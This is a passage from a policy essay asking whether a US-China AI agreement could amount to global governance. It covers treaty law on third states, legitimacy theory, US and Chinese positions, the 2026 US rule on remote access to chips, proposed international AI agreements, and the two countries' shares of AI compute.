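The count is also out of date. The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel did not exist in 2024, and nearly 170 states have since attended the Dialogue's first session. In February 2026 the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in signing the Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. A new count that included this declaration would find fewer than 118 states with no involvement. But about 100 UN members did not sign it, and those that did sign did not necessarily shape it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency,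 ITU, found that a small number of countries still set the agenda and that over 100 had "no meaningful voice in AI governance". The report came out before the Dialogue's first session, where those countries could at least speak.

### What a treaty can do to a state that has not joined it

The law of treaties partly supports the excluded states. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for "third states", meaning states that are not party to it, without their consent.

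The principle predates the convention. In the Treaty of Versailles, the victors of the First World War declared that the customs-free zones on French soil around Geneva no longer suited present conditions. France argued that this clause had abolished the zones. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, held that the clause bound Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

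None of the US-China understandings on AI is a treaty, so Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would matter only if the two governments turned one into a treaty. If they agreed by treaty to ban the training of models above a certain size anywhere in the world, and Brazil stayed out, Brazil would have to comply under Article 35 only if the two parties intended to bind it and it expressly accepted the obligation in writing.

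A treaty can give rights to outside states more easily than it can impose duties on them. Suppose the treaty also promised to warn any state threatened by an AI incident. Under Article 36, Brazil could acquire a right to the warning without signing anything, because the law presumes that a state assents to a benefit until it indicates otherwise. Under Article 37, the two powers could not cancel that right on their own if they had meant it to be irrevocable without Brazil's consent. They would also normally need Brazil's consent to change a duty that it had accepted.

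In 1977 the United States and Panama agreed to keep the Panama Canal open to the ships of all nations on equal terms, and they attached a protocol that any state could join. A US-China treaty could similarly promise AI warnings to all countries while remaining bilateral.

Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders as customary law, which happens if states in general follow the rule and believe that the law requires them to. In 1969, the International Court of Justice required that practice to be extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affected. It rejected an attempt by Denmark and the Netherlands to hold West Germany to a rule for dividing the seabed from a convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. Rules on frontier AI would specially affect the United States and China, so their practice would count for a lot.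 But two countries could not create a general custom alone, and a state that objected persistently while the custom was forming could exempt itself.

Some lawyers go further and argue that certain treaties, usually called "objective regimes", are valid for all states from the start because they settle the status of a territory or waterway. In 1856 Britain, France and Russia agreed that the Åland Islands in the Baltic should stay unfortified. When Finland and Sweden disputed the islands in 1920, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that Finland had to respect the arrangement and that Sweden could insist on it, although neither had signed the agreement.

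The Antarctic Treaty is the most cited modern example. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, and each party promises to make appropriate efforts to ensure that "no one" acts there against the treaty's principles. Many governments outside the treaty have respected it in practice, but that does not prove they had a legal duty to. Malaysia led a campaign against the treaty at the UN in the 1980s because it saw the parties as an exclusive group that had taken control of a continent, but it joined the treaty in 2011.

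The International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention, considered an article on objective regimes in 1964 and dropped it, partly because it doubted that states would accept one. It thought the rules on third-party rights and on custom could serve the same purpose. The idea would also be hard to extend to AI, because software that anyone can copy has no location whose status a treaty could settle. The rules for the Åland Islands and Antarctica applied to places, and the states that made them had some special connection to the place or at least a presence there.

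So the law clearly supports the claim that the United States and China cannot legislate for the rest of the world, but the same limit applies to every treaty. The UN convention that Erdoğan wants would bind only the states that joined it, even if 190 did. If the United States stayed out, Article 34 would protect it from the convention as fully as it protects Brazil from a US-China treaty. The convention would differ in being open to every state. Article 34 also covers only legal duties, and powerful states can impose practical effects on others without their consent.

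### The argument from legitimacy

Many who object to a two-power deal care less about legal duties than about being subject to decisions they had no part in. According to a UN press release on the advisory body's findings, the impacts of AI risk "being imposed on most people without their having any say". IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes the passage. This is an argument about legitimacy, and *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, is one of the most careful treatments of it.

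"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions", by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, defines legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them, and if those people have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to obstruct, whether or not they like a particular rule. The definition was meant for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them.

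Buchanan and Keohane rejected the simplest test, which is whether states have consented. Many governments do not represent their people, so their consent proves little, and weak states may sign because they have no real alternative. They also rejected global democracy as a test, because nobody can build it at present. Their own standard combines several conditions:

- Democratic states must give their continuing consent.
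- The institution must not persistently violate the most basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that the feasible alternatives would not.
- Its conduct must match its own procedures and stated goals.
- It must give outsiders enough reliable information to judge it, and must allow them to contest its goals as well as its performance.

This standard supports Guterres's position less than one might expect. It does not require an institution to include every government, since including a dictator does nothing for the people he rules. It also requires an institution only to be better than the feasible alternatives, not to match an ideal, so a small group could in principle govern legitimately where a universal body would achieve nothing.

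A US-China pact that decided which AI models other countries could use would fail Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy fairly badly. Only one of the two countries making it is a democracy. India, Brazil, Japan and the democracies of Europe would not have consented, and if the negotiations resembled the ones so far, outsiders would have very little information with which to judge the result. The pact might still be better than the alternatives, but Buchanan and Keohane do not accept good results as a substitute for consent.

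The incident channel, by contrast, makes no rules for other countries, so it exercises hardly any authority over them that needs justifying. The secrecy about how it works is a weakness, because other countries cannot tell whether it protects them, but the US and China do not need their permission to talk to each other.

### What Washington rejects and what it accepts

The American government has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI since 2025, usually through Michael Kratsios. At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That year, the United States also told the UN's disarmament committee that attempts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" and insisted on national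 sovereignty. In the same passage, it offered to engage with other countries to encourage innovation.

Kratsios gave the reasons at more length in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in New Delhi in February. He argued that AI governance must serve particular people and so "must be local". In his view, countries gain nothing from international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He wanted countries to buy American technology, adapt it and run it under their own laws, and he hoped this would be an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy".

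Kratsios's worry about developing countries is close to Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping. Both expect safety rules to benefit the countries and companies that are already ahead. Pakistan concludes that more countries should help write the rules, while Kratsios concludes that there should be no global rules.

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that he said this just as Altman and Amodei were heading to the UN to ask for oversight, and days before his meeting with Xi. At the Security Council the next day, Kratsios said that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. The Turkish state news agency,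 Anadolu Ajansı, reported in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* that he saw no reason to pause development or create new structures of global governance. By the end of that week, Washington had announced the dialogue and the incident channel with Beijing.

The same combination appeared in Shenzhen in November. Trump gave a warning about regulation that Euronews summed up as a rejection of global AI regulation, but he still reached the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described. After the May summit, according to ORF Middle East, Trump had spoken of "possibly working together for guardrails".

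These positions are consistent if Washington objects only to authority above the national government, and not to talks, declarations or deals. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". In the same appearance, he said that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he recommended partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework.

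US practice has varied. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The second Trump administration declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris summit in 2025, and CSIS read Kratsios's speech that September as sceptical of voluntary agreements too. The United States then signed the Delhi Declaration, at the same summit where Kratsios had restated its rejection of global governance. US resistance to voluntary texts seems to have softened, but its resistance to central authority has not.

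The American argument is weakened by the fact that the central authority it opposes barely exists. The UN Dialogue cannot order anyone to do anything. When the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the dialogue, it wrote that this "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI". The General Assembly can only recommend AI policies to states, the United States can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council, and no treaty would bind the United States without its consent. Kratsios can fairly answer that he was warning of a drift toward central authority. Guterres wants independent oversight, Erdoğan wants a treaty, and Amodei suggested to the Security Council a system for states to verify each other's commitments. But the United States could reject each of these proposals as it came up and still take part in the discussion.

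The appeal to national law is stronger, because voters can remove a legislature that regulates AI badly but cannot remove a UN committee. Buchanan and Keohane's condition about democratic consent reflects a similar concern. National law helps less when the harm starts abroad. Australia's parliament can pass AI laws, but it cannot send inspectors into a company in California.

### China's position

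China wants the UN to lead global AI governance. In July 2025, three days after the United States released its AI plan, China published a plan for global AI governance with the UN as the main forum. At the Security Council that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu criticised "high fences around a small yard", meaning American export controls, and argued for standards that countries develop by consensus. CSIS also reports a Chinese warning that AI governance might become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". On 31 July 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said China would work through the UN on major questions about the future of global AI governance, according to China Daily (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that at the Security Council meeting in September 2026, China again called for shared global governance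 while the United States rejected international controls.

China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, while negotiating with Washington in private. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Guterres welcomed it as a "natural development" of a proposal Xi made in 2023. Beijing has not presented its dialogue with the United States in such terms, and in September it announced the dialogue as one item in a list of bilateral results. China therefore seems to agree with its critics that a deal between two powers is not global governance, and it looks to other bodies for that.

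This position serves China's interests well. CSIS argues that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence, especially while the United States stays away. Standards written by consensus would dilute American power more than Chinese power. Supporting a universal process also requires little of China as long as it produces no inspections. Chatham House, the London think tank, judges that China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes for verification. If that is right, Beijing would resist a strong UN regime at almost the same point as Washington, though it has not had to say so.

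### Whether universal bodies settle for too little

The standard reply to Guterres is that a body open to everyone agrees only on what its least willing member will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme in 1980. It applies when every significant party has to agree and they consider the proposal purely on its own merits, because each can then strike out whatever it dislikes.

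The UN's work on AI fits this description quite well. CSIS calls the resolution that created the Dialogue a "minimum common denominator" outcome that left serious disagreements in place, and the resolution kept military AI off the agenda. The Security Council debate in September 2026 suggests that a text acceptable to France, Russia and the United States would contain very little. France, which chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism. Russia's deputy ambassador said that human control mattered, but that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue must rest on consensus, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026).

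States can get around a blocked consensus by voting, but then they risk losing the countries that matter most. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia never joined, and the United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no country that has such weapons has joined it. Türkiye could probably assemble a majority for an AI convention in the same way. If neither the United States nor China ratified it, the convention would be open to all countries but would cover almost none of the companies that build frontier models.

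Universal bodies do have one advantage in bargaining. Underdal's law applies when states consider each proposal separately, but a large negotiation can combine several. Most developing countries want access to AI, and some of the states that build it want restraint from everyone else. A package could give each side something it would not get separately, which is harder to arrange when only the two leading developers negotiate.

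The reply may show that a small group would achieve more, but an agreement between two states is still not open to the other 191. When two governments disagree as much as these do, their agreement is also limited to what the less willing one will accept. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed on an exchange of views and a channel with no published rules. Nearly 170 states had also exchanged views in Geneva two months earlier.

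## The views that it counts, in practice or as a first stage

People who think a US-China AI agreement could count as global governance make one of two arguments. Some judge an arrangement by its effects, and argue that if two governments control an activity, an agreement between them governs it everywhere, including in states that didn't sign. Others accept that a global regime has to be open to every state, but see a deal between two powers as the way such a regime begins.

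Both arguments depend on a stronger agreement than the present one. An example would be an agreement between the United States and China that no company could release a model able to help plan a biological attack until testers had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

### Great powers as managers

The Australian scholar Hedley Bull gave the classic version of the argument from effects in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull thought that states form a society with some order, even with no government above them, and that the great powers supply part of that order. They do so partly by managing their relations with one another, which means preserving a balance of power, controlling crises and limiting wars. They also use their superior strength to give the rest of the world some central direction, separately in their own regions or jointly.

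The incident channel is a small example of crisis control. Central direction would include the imagined ban on dangerous releases and the protocol against non-state actors that Bessent wanted in May. Werbach (2025) similarly argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the hard problems of AI oversight will need the direct involvement of both dominant countries, and that neither can fully address the risks alone.

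For Bull, a strong state is a great power only if other states also recognise that it has special rights and duties, a condition that people who cite him sometimes leave out. To keep that recognition, it has to meet some of their demands and find a place for the secondary powers. Guterres's complaint about "a handful of countries" suggests that many governments do not grant the United States and China this standing on AI. Bull had doubts about the superpowers of his own day, and asked in a 1980 essay whether they had become "the great irresponsibles".

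The political scientist Daniel Drezner made a stronger claim in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). After studying rules on finance, the internet, genetically modified food and drug patents, he concluded that global rules work when the governments of the largest economies agree on them, and fail when those governments disagree. Large economies have this influence because companies that want to sell in their markets must meet their rules, and small countries that depend on those markets have good reason to adopt the rules too. If many small countries object, the large ones can write the rules in a club that excludes them and pressure whoever refuses.

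Money laundering is one of his examples. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against it. In June 2000 the task force published a list of 15 uncooperative jurisdictions and told banks in its member countries to take special care in dealing with them. It added eight more in 2001. Hardly any of the listed jurisdictions had helped write the standards, but all of them changed their laws or practices enough to satisfy the task force, so the list was empty by October 2006.

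Drezner's theory fits a US-China deal only partly, because the great powers in his book were the United States and the European Union. A US-China deal would leave out the EU, which has about 450 million people and already has its own AI law, so it could not settle what companies may sell there. It would be better at settling what companies may build, because that depends much more on where the developers are than on where the customers are.

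The theory also requires the large economies to agree. When they disagree and each gathers allies around its own rules, Drezner calls the result "rival standards". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes China's World AI Cooperation Organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international initiative on AI supply chains. Two initiatives, each with its own allies, look much more like rival standards than like a concert of great powers.

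### How a rule reaches countries that never agreed to it

If the two governments agreed on the imagined ban, it could affect third states in four ways. The first is through control over domestic developers. Each government would order its own companies to hold back untested models, and people elsewhere could use only what those companies released.

The United States has already shown that it can control the release of AI models. In 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank calls the result a secret, de facto licensing system. China has its own licensing system, under which its internet regulator assesses chatbots. When Xi said in July that AI must stay under human control, some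 experts took it as a hint that Beijing might restrict open-weight releases if they caused security problems. Such restrictions would fill a gap in the American system, which exempts Chinese open-weight models.

The second route is supply. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, or a whole country, almost at once. Restricting chips takes longer to have an effect, since those already delivered keep running, but a data centre needs more of them to expand. Control over supply is weakest for open-weight models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that developers around the world increasingly build on Chinese models that they can download at little or no cost. A ban by the two powers could stop the next such model from being released, but neither government could recall copies already downloaded.

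A third route is an export rule that still applies to a product after it leaves the country. The American chip rule of November 2026 is an unusually far-reaching example.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

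The new rule narrows that exception. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side in the AI dialogue, so the same department was negotiating with China and restricting it. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

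Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that can apply even when the buyer and seller are both foreign. Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor and wants to buy chips from a dealer in Singapore. The chips come under American rules because they are American products, or because a foreign factory made them with American technology. If the dealer knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, it needs a licence from Washington.

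"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of a large data centre. Capacity in linked data centres counts together, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several buildings. The rule also covers changes of use after the original sale, so the owner cannot safely start with Japanese customers and switch to Chinese ones later. A centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

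That last phrase explains why the United States does not need Malaysia's agreement. US inspectors have no authority in Johor, but an operator there that ignores the rule may never get another advanced chip.

The rule also affects customers who have nothing to do with China. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian company now needs a licence from Washington to get these chips, even though an American company operating in Brazil may be exempt.

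The governments concerned have largely gone along with the rule. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country was prepared and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the likely effects.

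Some countries were doing work that American export policy depends on before the rule existed. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested, and found empty server racks. Megaspeed denies allegations that it passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Malaysia was checking with its customs service whether chips brought into the country had since left.

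This is good evidence that one power can set rules for data centres on the other side of the world, but weaker evidence about what two powers could do together, because the rule is unilateral and targets China. A joint version would have to license buyers based on how they use the chips instead of where they are headquartered. China tried the same technique in October 2025, when it announced licence requirements for certain goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but it then suspended the measure as part of a trade truce. Both governments therefore know how to write such rules, but they have used them mainly against each other.

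The American version also depends on foreign demand for American chips. Fudan University argues that the reach of American controls abroad is shrinking, and that restrictions may push China to build its own supply chain faster.

### Imitation

The last route is imitation, in which governments copy each other without being pressured. In November 2023, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test the safety of advanced AI. Japan, Singapore and several other countries followed in 2024, and Werbach notes that China created a counterpart in 2025.

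Britain then replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December the international network of these institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Other governments may have had their own reasons, but it seems likely that they noticed what Washington and London were doing, and governments can imitate a retreat as easily as a restriction.

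A joint US-China standard would be attractive for other countries to copy. Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, proposes that the two countries develop common approaches to classifying risks and testing models, and recognise each other's standards. A country with no testers of its own could adopt the joint standard at almost no cost. But a government can copy a standard without paying anyone to enforce it, so this is probably the least reliable of the four routes.

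### Reach without consent

The main objection to judging by effects is that power over people who have not agreed to it is domination, however well the powerful behave. The philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination in *Republicanism* (1997) as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. On this definition, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master can stop being kind at any time. Malaysia's data-centre industry is in a much milder version of that position. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom, and no government in the region had a vote on it.

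The danger of withdrawal is not theoretical either. American chip policy has changed direction several times in two years:

- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule.
- In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system, after protests from industry and from American allies.
- In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
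- On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that companies with Chinese parents need licences even when they are located elsewhere, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain.
- In November 2026 it restricted remote access and formally repealed most of the 2025 system.

Some of these changes helped other countries and some hurt them. A government that had planned its economy around any one of them would have had to start again within about a year. If China joined in, a rule might last longer, since two governments would have to agree to change it, but a dispute over tariffs might also end it suddenly.

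Defenders of the effects view reply that results matter more than who signed when the aim is to prevent catastrophe. If the imagined ban stopped someone from releasing an engineered virus, a family in Nairobi would be as safe as if Kenya had ratified a treaty. Waiting for Kenya to sign could delay the ban by years, and the virus might be released before then.

I find this hard to dismiss for a rule that narrow, because nearly every government wants to stop engineered pandemics and hardly any would be worse off for it.

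The appeal to results is much less convincing for a rule that decides who may run a data centre, where some countries gain at the expense of others. It also depends on the results being achieved. Two governments could set the test too low, or quietly exempt their own companies. In a September post quoted by the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster demanded that Washington first prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies". Other countries could demand the same of both powers.

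States can withdraw from most treaties too, but they usually have to give notice. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires three months. The November chip rule took effect three days after BIS made the text public, and anyone may comment on it until 19 January 2027, two months after it began to apply. The two powers could make their rules less arbitrary without giving anyone else a vote, by publishing them in advance, giving reasons and hearing appeals from the countries affected. That would answer part of Pettit's worry, but the arrangement still would not be a global regime, because other states would have no way to join.

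### An agreement built to grow

Supporters of the second view want other states to join, but think someone has to go first and expect it to be the two powers. They can point to a precedent in banking. In January 1987, American bank regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal on how much capital banks should hold against losses. Other rich countries, including Japan, did not want their banks to face a standard set in New York and London without them, so they negotiated. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from 12 countries, issued a common standard, which more than 100 countries eventually adopted. The case shows how quickly a deal between two countries can spread when both control something that others need, but it shows little about whether rivals can make the first deal, because the United States and Britain were close allies.

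A US-China agreement would need several features to spread in this way. The most basic is an accession clause, which lets a state that did not negotiate a treaty join it later. Its wording matters because some clauses make each newcomer bargain for its terms. China, for example, applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization only in December 2001. For its first 12 years as a member, its terms let other members restrict surges of Chinese goods more easily than they could restrict each other's.

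Other countries also need a reason to join. An AI agreement could offer them warnings of incidents, access to chips and models, or help with testing. In China Focus, a student proposed that the United States and China jointly train officials in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America, arguing that neither Washington's technology exports nor Beijing's talk of multilateral frameworks serves those regions well alone. Countries that stay out can also face sanctions or lose chip supplies. The same measure often both rewards members and penalises outsiders, as when only members are exempt from a licence requirement.

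Inspection is harder, because the United States and China can watch each other with satellites and intelligence agencies, but Uruguay cannot watch either of them. Before it accepted limits on its own AI industry, Uruguay would want inspectors who answered to all the members and had access to data centres in both Texas and Guizhou, and it would want to see what they found. A third country would have little reason to trust an agreement that the two powers verified only for each other.

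An agreement can also expand to cover more subjects without adding members. The Center for American Progress recommended that Washington and Beijing begin with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI and expand it over time. It expected the United States to coordinate with allies before seriously considering joint testing or regulation with China. That would give allies some influence over the American position without making them members.

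### Three designs

Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to build a wider agreement, which differ most in who goes first. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's regulations and enforcement met international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

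The model comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. In January 2014 it downgraded India, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The threat to the airlines gave the Indian government a reason to inspect Indian aircraft itself, so American officials never had to inspect them all.

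AI would be harder to police in this way. Officials can see an aircraft when it lands at an airport, but they cannot tell by looking at a car which AI system helped to design it. Import bans of this kind could also conflict with world trade law, which generally forbids WTO members to treat identical goods differently based on their origin, so governments would have to rely on an exception. The chip controls look more practical. If the United States and China founded the organisation together, they could offer access to their enormous markets, and most countries would probably find certification worth the trouble.

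The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, gives the two powers a much larger role. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform, and monitor those above 10²². This limit is severe, since by the paper's estimate DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

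Scher and colleagues also argue that two countries would not be enough. By their estimate, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and expect most states to join once they understand the risks. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would pressure other states through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt their AI projects if necessary.

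*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a related draft treaty that puts this more bluntly. The treaty would require its parties to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in states that had not joined.

Britain proposes to start with a larger group. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, to be negotiated during its presidency of the G20 in 2027, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

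- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first two demands overlap with what Washington and Beijing already discuss. Xi and Bessent have both spoken of human control, and the incident channel is a private form of reporting between the two governments. The demand for independent checks goes much further than anything they have agreed to. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

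The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Counting the countries in those two unions, it covers about half of the UN's members, so the Compact would begin with far more governments than a bilateral deal. But the G20 works by consensus, has no permanent staff to carry out inspections and does not make binding law. The United States used its 2026 presidency to introduce the "Carolina Principles", which advised governments to reserve new regulation for novel problems, and Burnham would need Trump to accept more than those principles.

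| | Who starts | Who may join | What draws them in | Who inspects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trager and colleagues | States that create the organisation; the plan does not depend on any particular two | Countries whose regulation meets the standards | Access to markets and possibly to chips | The organisation checks countries, which regulate their own companies |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Ideally every state | Security and AI infrastructure; sanctions for those outside | Coalition inspectors, alongside American and Chinese intelligence |
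| Manchester Compact | Britain, through the G20 | The G20 first; no published terms for others | Expertise from Britain's AI Security Institute | Independent experts, under standards still to come |

The certification plan has the strongest claim to become a global regime, because a country can qualify by meeting a published standard, regardless of its alliances. Poor countries would still need money and trained staff to meet it. MIRI's draft has the widest intended reach and gives the founders the most power. The Compact requires the least of its members, so it is the easiest to sign but may also be the easiest to ignore.

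### Whether the founders would open the club

Critics of the first-stage view expect the founders to settle the important rules before other countries join. This has happened with AI on a small scale. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20 endorsed principles taken from them. China, which is not an OECD member, accepted a text that other governments had written. It gave up little because the principles are vague and voluntary, but a country that accepted limits on training or inspections of data centres would give up more.

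Bessent has been fairly open about wanting this advantage. According to Fudan University, he said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". In Fudan's reading, he also sees the US-China dialogue as a possible blueprint for regulation elsewhere, including in Europe.

Founders may also keep control after others have joined. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement can respond faster when fewer parties must approve a change, and AI does move quickly. They expect the council to admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Most countries have neither, and could belong to the coalition for decades without a seat. The Basel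 Committee's history also gives the critics some support. China, India and Brazil joined only in 2009, two decades after the committee's first standard, when a financial crisis that began in rich countries had damaged the original members' reputation.

The reply is that the two founders would soon need to admit other countries to the club. Their agreement would lose value as others caught up, and Werbach doubts that two powers will continue to dominate advanced AI. They would also need help from the start, because a limit on chips would depend on the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, on Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, and on countries such as Malaysia that host data centres. Each could ask for a say in return for cooperating. A country close to building frontier models could ask for more, so founders who waited too long would have to concede more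 to bring it in.

This reply works well for countries with something to withhold, but it offers little to Uruguay or Kenya, whose cooperation the founders could do without. Such countries would have to rely on terms in the first text, including a right to join under published conditions, a fixed date for reviewing the rules and a vote for later members. The September announcements contain none of these terms, though the founders could promise them fairly easily at the outset, before they had grown used to deciding alone.

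## How much of advanced AI the two countries control

The argument from effects is strong only if the United States and China control nearly all of the activity that an agreement would restrict, and continue to control it.

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two nations largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). A US-China agreement on how people use AI would therefore have low coverage, while one on how companies build it could have high coverage. The coverage of an agreement on building AI would also depend on whether one counts data centres, developers, chip factories or open-weight models.

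### Compute

About 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States or China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States has 72% and China has about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI chips around the world through customs and production records. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

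The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), citing the same research, reported that the United States accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips were weaker.

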